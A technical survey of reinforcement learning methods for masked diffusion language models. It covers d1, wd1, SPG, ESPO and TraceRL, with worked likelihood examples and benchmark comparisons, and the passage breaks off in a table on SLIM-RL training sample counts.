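# Reinforcement learning for diffusion language models along their own decoding trajectories

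## Masked diffusion language models and reinforcement learning

A masked diffusion language model starts from an answer in which every position holds a placeholder called a mask. Over several steps, it replaces the masks with tokens (words or pieces of words) until none remain. The order in which it fills the positions depends partly on its own predictions. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, from left to right. A masked diffusion model can fill several positions in one step, which saves time, and it can use text on both sides of a masked position.

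Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less probable. This has worked well for autoregressive models in mathematics and programming, and since 2025 researchers have been applying it to masked diffusion models. The usual update needs the probability of an answer, which is hard to compute for a masked diffusion model because it can reach the same answer through a huge number of decoding paths. A growing number of methods therefore train on the partly masked texts that the model produced while decoding.

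### Training on random masks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, the model behind many of the later experiments, with a simple recipe. Take a text $x_0$ and draw a masking ratio $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Replace each token by a mask with probability $t$, independently of the others, to get the damaged text $x_t$. The network reads $x_t$ and gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position. The loss is

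$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\in M}\ell_j\right],\qquad \ell_j=-\log p_\theta(\text{true token at } j\mid x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $M$ the set of masked positions, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over texts, masking ratios and masks. The sum is the cross-entropy on only the masked tokens, and it penalizes the network more when it gives the original token a lower probability.

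The factor $1/t$ compensates for the smaller number of targets at low masking ratios, as Kim and No explain in *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026). In a 200-token text, $t = 0.1$ leaves about 20 tokens to predict and multiplies their losses by 10, while $t = 0.8$ leaves about 160 and multiplies their losses by 1.25. The total weight is about 200 in both cases. With this weighting, the loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text under the model, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the likelihood. Fine-tuning on questions and answers works the same way, except that only the answer is masked.

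A perfectly trained network would return, for each masked position, the true distribution of the missing token given the visible ones. This distribution does not depend on $t$, because the visible tokens already contain all the relevant information. One network therefore has to predict the missing tokens for every possible pattern of masked positions.

### Decoding in steps and blocks

Decoding begins with a fully masked answer of preset length. At each step, the network predicts tokens for all masked positions at once, the decoder commits some of them, and the remaining positions stay masked for the next step. The decoding trajectory is the sequence of partly masked texts from the fully masked answer to the finished one. The number of steps is adjustable. For a 256-token answer, the decoder commits one token per step if it uses 256 steps and an average of two if it uses 128.

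The decoder must choose which positions to commit. Nie and colleagues note that a purely random choice in principle fits the training process, but practical decoders mostly start with the positions where the model is most certain. This is called confidence-based decoding, and its variants differ, among other things, in whether they commit a fixed number of tokens per step or all those above a certainty threshold. The usual measure of certainty is the probability of the most likely token at a position. Another is entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many.

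Most decoders also divide the answer into blocks of consecutive positions. They complete the blocks from left to right but can fill the positions within each block in any order. A common setting splits a 256-token answer into eight blocks of 32 tokens. Larger blocks restrict the order less. Decoding is strictly left to right when each block holds one token, and can follow any order when a single block covers the whole answer.

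LLaDA uses blocks only during decoding, and its attention always covers the whole text. *SDAR* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) builds blocks into the model itself. An SDAR model attends only to the current block and earlier ones, so the decoder can store and reuse its computations for finished blocks.

### The texts that decoding visits

An answer of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ possible mask patterns, and random masking spreads training across them. Decoding visits a negligible fraction of these patterns, as Kim, Geuter and colleagues point out in *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026).

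Decoding in blocks already restricts the model to a small fraction of the possible mask patterns. With eight blocks of 32 tokens, every text that occurs during decoding has finished blocks on the left, at most one block in progress, and blank blocks on the right. While the fifth block is in progress, the 128 positions to its left are visible and the 96 to its right are masked. Random masking at $t = 0.5$ produces that arrangement with probability $2^{-224}$. The pattern inside the block is also far from random, because the positions where the model is most confident are filled first. The visible tokens differ too, since during decoding they are the model's own output, including its mistakes, whereas in training they come from finished text.

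He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, regard this mismatch as a serious obstacle to training for reasoning, because the updates improve predictions in contexts that poorly reflect those of decoding. There is some evidence that removing the mismatch helps. Kim and colleagues pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on masks that followed the decoder's order, and it reached a given accuracy in up to 2.3 times fewer iterations than with random masks. This result lends only indirect support to reinforcement learning on a model's own trajectories, because the gain was in training speed, the model was small, and every visible position held a correct token from the training text.

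### The probability of a step and of an answer

Suppose the decoder has reached the partly masked text $x_t$ and commits tokens at a set of positions $S_t$. Given that choice of positions, the probability of the step is the product of the probabilities of its committed tokens. Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, build their method on this product:

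$$P_{\text{step}}=\prod_{i\in S_t}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network, reading $x_t$, gives to the token committed at position $i$. In this notation $t$ counts decoding steps downwards and is no longer a masking ratio. All the factors come from a single forward pass, one run of the network. Multiplying the step probabilities along the trajectory gives the probability of the answer's tokens along that particular path, the form that *TraceQuery* (2026) uses.

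The product treats tokens committed together as independent, but they often are not. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives the example of a decoder that should write "New York" or "Mexico City" but writes "New City". To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.5 each when both positions are masked, and gives either word 0.8 once the other is visible. The remaining probability goes to "Mexico" in the first position and "City" in the second, and each of these also rises to 0.8 once the other is visible.

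| Answer | One token at a time, either order | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Mexico City | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| New City | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Mexico York | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The same network gives "New York" a probability of 0.40 when it commits one word at a time and 0.25 when it commits both at once, which makes the nonsensical answers as likely as the sensible ones. The predictions for each position are already exact in this example, so improving them would not help. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the unavoidable loss from committing several tokens at once equals their conditional total correlation, a measure of how strongly they depend on one another given the visible text. The loss is about 0.19 nats here and would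 be zero if the two words were independent.

The sequence likelihood is the total probability of an answer, summed over every decoding trajectory that ends in it:

$$p_\theta(y\mid q)=\sum_{\tau\to y}p_\theta(\tau\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $\tau$ is a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory now includes the probability that the decoder picks the trajectory's positions at the steps where they occur. A decoder that always commits one word at a time gives "New York" a likelihood of 0.40. If the decoder instead commits either one word or both, with equal probability, the likelihood is 0.325.

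The sum is easy to compute for two words, but $N$ tokens can be decoded one at a time in $N!$ orders, as Ni, Wang and colleagues observe in *The Flexibility Trap* (2026). Ten tokens have 3,628,800 orders, and for 256 tokens the number has 507 digits. Steps that commit several tokens add further trajectories, so three tokens have 6 orders but 13 trajectories in total. If all the network's predictions came from one coherent joint distribution, every one-at-a-time order would give the same product, so any one order would suffice. Trained networks only approximate this, and committing several tokens at once breaks the equality even when the distribution is coherent.

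The probability of a single recorded trajectory is far easier to compute. If the decoder logs which tokens it committed at each step, the product of token probabilities along the path can be calculated exactly, with one forward pass per step. He and colleagues put that at about 256 passes for a standard reasoning answer, whereas an autoregressive model needs only one pass to compute the probability of the whole answer. Much of the work on training along trajectories is about reducing the number of passes.

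### Rewards, rollouts and GRPO

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a checker, a program that tests whether an answer is right. Singh and Belilovsky, for instance, reward answers to school mathematics problems for their format and an exact match with the correct final answer. For a small Sudoku, they reward the format and the fraction of empty cells the model filled correctly. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it samples, together with the steps that produced it, is called a rollout.

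*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that most of this work starts from, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, for autoregressive models. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

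If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, subtract only the mean, on the ground that dividing biases the estimated gradient. Their advantages in this example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

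For token $k$ of rollout $i$, GRPO then computes the score

$$s_{i,k}=\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,k}A_i\big)$$

It averages the scores over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, subtracts a penalty $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and adjusts the policy to maximize the result.

The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is the current probability of token $k$ in rollout $i$, given the question and all tokens to its left, divided by the probability that token had when the model sampled the rollout. It starts at 1 and changes as the model is updated. The second ratio, $\bar\rho_{i,k}$, is $\rho_{i,k}$ clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct rollout once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down the probability of a token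 in a wrong rollout once it has fallen by 20%. If each batch is used for only one update, the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

The amount subtracted is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, a frozen copy usually from the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without such a penalty, a model can drift into producing odd text that satisfies the checker.

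The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is difficult to apply to a masked diffusion model because it conditions token $k$ on all tokens to its left, as an autoregressive model does. A masked diffusion model may produce token $k$ with later tokens visible and earlier ones still masked. In the example above, the probability of "York" was 0.5 or 0.8, depending on whether "New" was already visible. A method must therefore choose which partly masked text to use when it computes the ratio. Zhao and colleagues and their successors estimate the likelihood of the finished answer, while trajectory-based methods use partly masked texts that the decoder actually produced.

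GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the final answer is wrong, a decoding step that introduced the error and a step that nearly corrected it both receive an advantage of −0.58. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of the final reward each step should receive.

### Accuracy and coverage

Researchers usually report the accuracy of one answer per problem, which can hide how many problems a model could solve with more attempts. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the others scores 50%, while a model that solves each problem in 30% of its attempts scores 30%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model still solves 50% of the problems, but the second solves about 94%.

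Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, captures the difference. At larger $k$ it measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once under repeated sampling. The standard estimator draws $n$ answers to a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. With 16 samples, 2 correct and $k = 8$, it is 3,003/12,870, so pass@8 is about 0.77. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. The more obvious estimate, $1 - (1 - 2/16)^8$, treats the eight attempts as independent, each with the observed success rate of 2/16. It gives only 0.66 here, and it underestimates the true value on average.

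Coverage matters for training because an update can only reinforce a correct answer that appears in the rollouts. Ni and colleagues therefore treat pass@k before training as a proxy for what reinforcement learning can reach. After training, pass@k can show whether the model solves fewer problems within k attempts, which may happen even when single-answer accuracy rises.

### Three senses of "inference-aligned"

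Inference-aligned training, in its basic sense, means training on the partly masked texts that the model's own decoder produces. Training may also resemble decoding in its rule for the order in which positions are unmasked, or in settings such as block size, tokens per step and temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling). A method can match decoding in some of these respects but not others.

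PUMA, a supervised training method by Kim and colleagues, reveals positions in an order set by the current model's confidence, so it trains on the kind of masks that decoding creates. However, it fills those positions with correct tokens from the training text. Kim and colleagues compare it with PAPL, another supervised method, which keeps the random masks but gives more weight to tokens that the model already predicts well.

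Training and final decoding can follow different rules for the order in which tokens are unmasked, even when every training text comes from a rollout. Ni and colleagues sample their rollouts strictly from left to right, then decode the trained model in parallel. Parallel decoding would have produced different texts from the ones used in training.

Matching the training order to the decoding order does not always help. Kim and No tested this on the addition of 32-digit numbers, which has a natural order because carries run from the last digit to the first. They trained a network of 0.35 million parameters with random masks and decoded it by confidence. On sums in which a carry had to pass through at least 28 columns, it made errors in 0.8% of cases. Training with PUMA, which follows the confidence order, raised the error rate to 9.2%. The same PUMA-trained network made no errors when it decoded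 from the last digit backwards. PUMA training had strengthened the network's tendency to commit a digit before the digits that determine its carry. The base version of LLaDA-8B also failed on 8.5% of 200 such sums when decoding by confidence, but on none when decoding from the last digit. The LLaDA test does not show whether training in confidence order would make a model of that size worse, as it did the small network.

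Decoding settings can change scores by more than many training methods do. In *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured Dream-7B on school mathematics at 72.7% with a fixed number of tokens per step and at 57.8% when the decoder committed every token above a confidence threshold. LLaDA-8B scored 82.5% either way. Even careful experiments rarely use exactly the same settings in training and testing. Singh and Belilovsky keep the answer length, the blocks of 32 and the 128 steps the same, but they sample the order of positions at a temperature of 0.2 in training, so that rollouts explore different orders, and at 0 in testing.

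### Models and benchmarks

Three models or families of models recur in the experiments.

- LLaDA-8B has 8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned the Instruct version on 4.5 million question–answer pairs, without reinforcement learning.
- Dream-7B began as an autoregressive model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, took the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and continued training on 580 billion tokens with a masked diffusion objective.
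- SDAR is a family of block models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters and blocks of 4 to 64 tokens. Cheng and colleagues converted them from autoregressive models with a comparatively short extra training.

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA of the same size that outperforms both LLaDA and Dream on average. However, most reinforcement learning results are for the older models, which had more room to improve.

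Four of the six common benchmarks test mathematics and puzzles. Zhao and colleagues measured LLaDA-8B-Instruct on these four at three answer lengths, before any reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy at 128 / 256 / 512 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | 68.7 / 76.7 / 78.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from high-school competitions | 26.0 / 32.4 / 36.2 |
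| Countdown | Reach a target number with basic arithmetic on three given numbers | 20.7 / 19.5 / 16.0 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Complete a small number grid | 11.7 / 6.7 / 5.5 |

The other two, HumanEval and MBPP, test the ability to write short Python programs; Zhao and colleagues used 164 and 257 problems from them. LLaDA's starting score is low enough on the puzzles to allow a gain of fifty points, but too high on GSM8K. Starting scores also vary between laboratories. Wang and colleagues measured 82.5% on GSM8K, 4.3 points above the best figure for LLaDA-8B-Instruct in the table, so a difference of a few points between two methods means little unless the same group ran both under the same settings.

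## Training on estimated answer likelihoods: d1 and its successors

The earliest reinforcement learning methods for large masked diffusion models keep GRPO but replace its token probabilities with estimates made from the finished answer. The main attraction is speed. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) compared its estimate-based method with one that updates the model through every decoding step. On eight A100 GPUs, an update took 0.6 minutes with the estimate and 7.5 minutes with the full trajectory.

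### d1: one pass for the whole answer

The d1 recipe of Zhao and colleagues begins with supervised fine-tuning on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with detailed solutions that include checking and backtracking. The model learns to restore randomly masked tokens in these solutions. The reinforcement learning stage, called diffu-GRPO, then works as follows:

1. The model answers a question several times with its normal decoder, using 256 tokens, blocks of 32 and two tokens per step.
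2. A checker scores the answers, which gives each one its advantage.
3. The training program masks the entire answer, and masks each token of the question with probability 0.15. One forward pass on this text gives a probability for every token of the answer.
4. The program repeats the pass with the model that produced the rollouts and divides the two probabilities token by token. These ratios take the place of $\rho_{i,k}$ in the GRPO score.

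Steps 3 and 4 run several times on the same rollouts, each time with a new random mask on the question. The estimate for a whole answer of $L$ tokens is the sum

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y_k\mid q',\ \text{answer fully masked})$$

where $q'$ is the partly masked question. This is a mean-field approximation, meaning that it treats the tokens as independent of one another. In the earlier example, it makes "New City" as probable as "New York", although a decoder that commits one word at a time writes "New York" four times as often. Worked solutions suffer more, because the final number depends on the working and the pass hides all of it. The fully masked answer is also the only answer text on which diffu-GRPO trains, and decoding passes through it only once, at the start.

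Masking part of the question varies the input between updates, which lets the model learn more from each batch of rollouts before it overfits. Zhao and colleagues could make 12 or 24 updates per batch, where 2 is a common limit. Masking 10% or 30% of the question worked slightly better than masking none, but masking 70% made performance fall sharply after 3,000 steps.

They measured the contribution of each stage at a length of 256 tokens:

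| Training of LLaDA-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Supervised only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| diffu-GRPO only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both (d1) | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Most of the improvement on MATH-500 and Countdown came from reinforcement learning, so even a crude likelihood estimate can provide a useful training signal. The scores in the last two rows are somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the best results.

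### wd1: removing the ratio

A ratio of estimated probabilities is the exponential of the difference between two estimated log-probabilities, so an error of 1 in that difference multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, and an error of 3 multiplies it by about 20. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) removes the ratio to prevent this amplification.

Their derivation starts from a policy that maximizes the advantage but pays a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The optimum has a known form: the old policy's probabilities, multiplied by $\exp(\psi A)$ and rescaled to sum to 1, where $\psi$ sets how strongly the advantage counts. Training the model to imitate this optimum means raising the log-likelihood of each answer in proportion to its weight. Tang and colleagues add a mirror-image term that lowers the likelihood of poor answers, and minimize

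$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd1}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(-w_i^{+}+w_i^{-}\right)\log p_\theta(y_i\mid q),\qquad w_i^{\pm}=\frac{\exp(\pm\psi A_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\pm\psi A_j)}$$

For the earlier group with 2 correct answers out of 8, the advantages are +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. With $\psi=1$, the corresponding net weights $w^+-w^-$ are about +0.18 and −0.06, which have the same 3:1 proportion. Normalizing the weights within a group always preserves the proportion between the advantages when rewards take only two values, so the important change from diffu-GRPO is the removal of the ratio.

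Without the negative term, accuracy at 256 tokens fell from 80.8% to 65.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 13.7% on Countdown.

wd1 still takes $\log p_\theta(y_i\mid q)$ from d1's single pass over a fully masked answer. On mathematics, it gained almost nothing over diffu-GRPO at this length: 80.8% against 80.7% on GSM8K, and 34.4% for both on MATH-500. The puzzle results were much better, with 51.2% on Countdown against 27.0%. On Sudoku, wd1 scored 25.2% after 5,000 steps and 76.4% after 12,500, so the length of training accounts for much of that result. Each training step was also about a fifth faster than in d1, and wd1 needs no supervised stage.

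### SPG: a bound for each direction

The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is a better estimate of likelihood than a single pass. It is essentially the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, except that the training program masks exactly $l$ tokens of the answer, with $l$ drawn uniformly from 1 to $L$:

$$B_\theta(y\mid q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{j\in M}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid \text{masked copy},q)\right]\le\log p_\theta^{\text{rand}}(y\mid q)$$

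Here $p_\theta^{\text{rand}}$ is the probability of the answer if the model fills one position at a time in random order. For "New York" the ELBO is exactly the logarithm of 0.40, because the answer is equally probable in both orders. A single masked copy would give an estimate of 0.25 if both words are masked, or 0.64 if only one is. Estimates from a few copies are therefore noisy.

Raising a lower bound is a safe way to make a good answer more probable, but lowering it does not guarantee that a bad answer becomes less probable. SPG therefore uses an upper bound $U_\theta$ for answers with negative advantages and maximizes

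$$J_{\text{SPG}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\times\begin{cases}B_\theta(y_i\mid q)&\text{if }A_i\ge 0\\ U_\theta(y_i\mid q)&\text{if }A_i<0\end{cases}$$

Like wd1, this objective contains no ratio. Apart from a constant that does not affect training, the upper bound is

$$U_\theta(y\mid q)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[j\in M]}{t}\,p_\theta(y_j\mid x_t,q)^{\gamma}\right],\qquad\gamma\ge 1$$

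where $x_t$ is the answer masked at ratio $t$ and $\mathbf{1}[j\in M]$ is 1 if position $j$ is masked and 0 otherwise. The logarithm now stands outside the average. As a result, the gradient for each token depends mostly on the masked copies in which the model gave that token a high probability.

With only a few copies, taking the logarithm of an average also biases the estimate downwards. Wang and colleagues handle this by using an equal mixture of the two bounds for bad answers, which trains more stably but is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They compared the options, averaging accuracy over three answer lengths:

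| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Learning from bad answers at all made the largest difference. Replacing the lower bound with the mixture added 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH-500.

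### ESPO: one action per answer

UniGRPO, an earlier method, gives each token its own ratio based on that token's share of the ELBO. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, object that only the full sum is a bound on a likelihood, while a single term has no meaning as the probability of a token. Their method, ESPO, treats the whole answer as one action with one ratio:

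$$\rho_i=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\left[B_\theta(y_i\mid q)-B_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid q)\right]\right)$$

This ratio goes into the usual clipped GRPO score. Dividing by $L$ keeps it in a workable range. If the log-probability rises by 0.02 per token, the total rise over 256 tokens is 5.12, and the ratio without the division would be $e^{5.12}$, or about 167. With the division, it is about 1.02. Ou and colleagues also replaced the usual KL penalty, which contains a similar exponential, with half the squared difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference model's.

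ESPO reduces noise by using the same masks for the current and old models, so part of the sampling error cancels. Two masked copies per answer were enough in the main experiments. Going from one copy to four raised the time for 100 training steps on programming tasks by only 61%, because generating rollouts takes most of the computation.

Ou and colleagues trained four variants on Sudoku to separate the effects of the estimate and the ratio. Both variants with d1's one-pass estimate failed to learn effectively. Of the two that used the ELBO, the one with token-level ratios improved at first and then collapsed, while the one with whole-answer ratios trained stably to a high reward. Other experiments suggest that these failures are not inevitable. wd1 eventually reached 76.4% on Sudoku with the one-pass estimate, and Wang and colleagues' reimplementation of UniGRPO reached 67.0%, although their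 version of the task differed.

Researchers have also used the ELBO beyond small experiments. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes a related method that adds up the bound block by block and computes the contributions in parallel, so that reinforcement learning can handle much longer texts.

### Estimation error and mismatch

These methods have two separate problems. Their likelihood estimates are inaccurate, and they estimate the likelihood under a different decoder from the one that generated the rollouts. Ni and colleagues call the second problem a mismatch between sampler and learner. The rollouts come from confidence-based decoding, but the ELBO approximates the likelihood under random order.

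A made-up two-token answer shows the difference. With both positions masked, the model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.5 and the correct second token 0.2. Revealing the first token raises the second token's probability to 0.8, while revealing the second leaves the first at 0.5. The decoder always starts with the first position because the model's confidence is higher there.

| Quantity | Value for the answer |
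|---|---|
| Probability under the confidence-based decoder | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Likelihood under random order | (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Exponential of the ELBO | √(0.40 × 0.10) = 0.20 |
| d1's one-pass estimate | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

The ELBO and the one-pass estimate both underestimate the random-order likelihood of 0.25, and this shortfall is estimation error. The gap between 0.25 and 0.40 is the mismatch, which would remain even if a method computed that likelihood exactly.

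Decoding the rollouts in random order would remove the mismatch, but the model would solve fewer problems, so fewer rollouts would earn a reward. In tests by Ni and colleagues, LLaDA solved 78.6% of GSM8K problems with confidence-based decoding and 43.3% in random order.

Most of these fixes address estimation error. wd1 keeps the ratio from amplifying the error, SPG's upper bound corrects the error's direction for bad answers, and ESPO combines a better estimate with a ratio that is consistent with the bound. None of these changes makes the objective follow the order in which the decoder generates tokens.

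SPG reduces the mismatch through its choice of masks. It picks one block at random, leaves earlier blocks almost entirely visible, masks all later ones, and masks random tokens inside the chosen block. The resulting texts have the same left-to-right block structure as partly decoded texts. Replacing fully random masks with these raised average accuracy from 36.9% to 38.4% on MATH-500 and from 62.8% to 69.9% on Countdown. When SPG used only the upper bound for bad answers, the change raised accuracy on Countdown by 23.9 points but did not improve it on MATH-500. The order inside the block is still random, and the masks don't reflect which tokens the decoder committed together. Training on the recorded decoding steps would remove these differences but require more forward passes.

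### The same methods under different settings

Ni and colleagues re-ran d1, ESPO and SPG under one protocol to compare them with their own method. They trained all of the model's weights and decoded one token per step at a length of 256. The published mathematics results for all three methods used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the d1 and SPG results also used two-token decoding steps.

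| Method | GSM8K, published | GSM8K, re-run | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| ESPO | 82.3 | 84.7 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 86.9 | 40.0 | 41.8 |

The ranking stayed the same in the re-run, but d1's new scores were higher than ESPO's published scores on both benchmarks. SPG's lead over d1 on GSM8K shrank from 5.0 points to 3.1. The small difference between d1 and ESPO is only weak evidence that d1 is better, because a score near 40% on 500 problems has a sampling error of about 2 points.

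Other re-runs vary even more. Tang and colleagues obtained 78.2% on GSM8K and 34.4% on MATH-500 for d1, so the three sets of d1 results differ by up to 5.6 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH-500. On both benchmarks, that spread is wider than SPG's lead over d1 in the common protocol. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues ran SPG's public code for *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and measured 83.9% on GSM8K instead of 86.1%.

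Puzzle scores are harder still to compare. Before any further training, LLaDA scored 6.7% on Sudoku at this length in tests by Zhao and colleagues, 16.2% in tests by Ou and colleagues, and 27.7% in tests by Wang and colleagues, who put three solved examples in the prompt. A 4×4 Sudoku has only 288 possible completed grids, so a model could memorize them. Wang and colleagues kept the grids in the test set out of training, and SPG still reached 94.0%, so memorization alone does not explain its gain.

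In its own paper, ESPO improved on LLaDA at every answer length on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) tested the public checkpoints with parallel decoding and random sampling, and there ESPO did not improve on LLaDA in every setting.

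## Training on the recorded decoding trajectory: TraceRL and the SLIM-RL challenge

A training program can rebuild every partly masked text in a rollout from just the finished answer and the number of the step that committed each token. TraceRL, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, records these step numbers and computes its update on the rebuilt texts. d1 and its successors discard the step numbers and apply new masks to the finished answer. TraceRL's precision requires extra forward passes, which the 2026 SLIM-RL paper argues are unnecessary.

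### Each committed token as an action

Let $\tau_i(t)$ be the set of tokens that the decoder committed at step $t$ of rollout $i$, with steps now counted forwards. TraceRL treats each committed token as an action that the model took after seeing the question and the tokens from earlier steps. For a token $y_{i,k}$ committed at step $t$, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_{i,k}=\frac{p_\theta\big(y_{i,k}\mid q,\tau_i(1),\dots,\tau_i(t-1)\big)}{p_{\text{old}}\big(y_{i,k}\mid q,\tau_i(1),\dots,\tau_i(t-1)\big)}$$

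where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the rollouts. If the decoder wrote "New" and then "York" in the earlier example, "York" has a probability of 0.8 here. d1's single pass would give it 0.5, whatever the decoder did. The training program maximizes

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{|\tau_i(t)|}\sum_{k\in\tau_i(t)}\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,k}A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

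The clipped score is the same as in GRPO, which took it from the older PPO algorithm. Dividing by $|\tau_i(t)|$, the number of tokens in the step, gives every step equal weight. A token that the decoder committed alone therefore counts four times as much as each token in a group of four. With threshold decoding, this gives more weight to tokens from low-confidence steps, because the decoder commits a single token when its confidence in the rest is below the threshold.

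Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one measures the distance from the model that sampled the current batch, so it limits each update but doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. The objective scores only which token the model wrote at a position. Training affects the choice of position indirectly, by changing the model's confidence.

TraceRL is inference-aligned in the basic sense, and in the main experiments on SDAR models it is also aligned in order and settings. The rollouts and the faster of the two final tests both use blocks of 4 tokens, a temperature of 1.0 and a rule that commits every token with confidence above 0.9.

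### From one rollout to several training samples

For a model with full attention, such as LLaDA, the update requires a separate forward pass for every decoding step. With SDAR's block attention, one pass can score one step from every block at once. The input contains a finished copy of the answer beside the partly masked one, and each masked block attends to the finished copies of the blocks before it.

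Take an answer of eight tokens in two blocks of four. Suppose the decoder fills the first block in three steps, committing positions 1 and 3, then 4, then 2. It fills the second block in two steps, committing positions 5, 6 and 7, then 8. These five steps become three training samples:

| Sample | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All masked; score 1 and 3 | All masked; score 5, 6 and 7 |
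| 2 | 1 and 3 visible; score 4 | 5, 6 and 7 visible; score 8 |
| 3 | 1, 3 and 4 visible; score 2 | Already finished |

The number of samples equals the number of steps in the slowest block. A block of $K$ tokens takes at most $K$ steps, so a rollout yields at most $K$ samples, however long the answer is.

To reduce computation further, TraceRL merges every $s$ consecutive steps into one, where $s$ is the shrinkage parameter. The limit becomes $K/s$, rounded up. With $s=2$, the first block above has two merged steps, {1, 3, 4} and {2}, and the second block has only one, so two samples are enough. However, the program now scores position 4 with positions 1 and 3 masked, although the decoder had seen the tokens at those positions when it chose the token at position 4.

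Larger blocks make this trade-off harder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM-RL*, counted the samples on 1,000 answers to MATH-500 problems:

| Block size $K$ | Merged steps $s$ | Maximum samples | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 12.92 |
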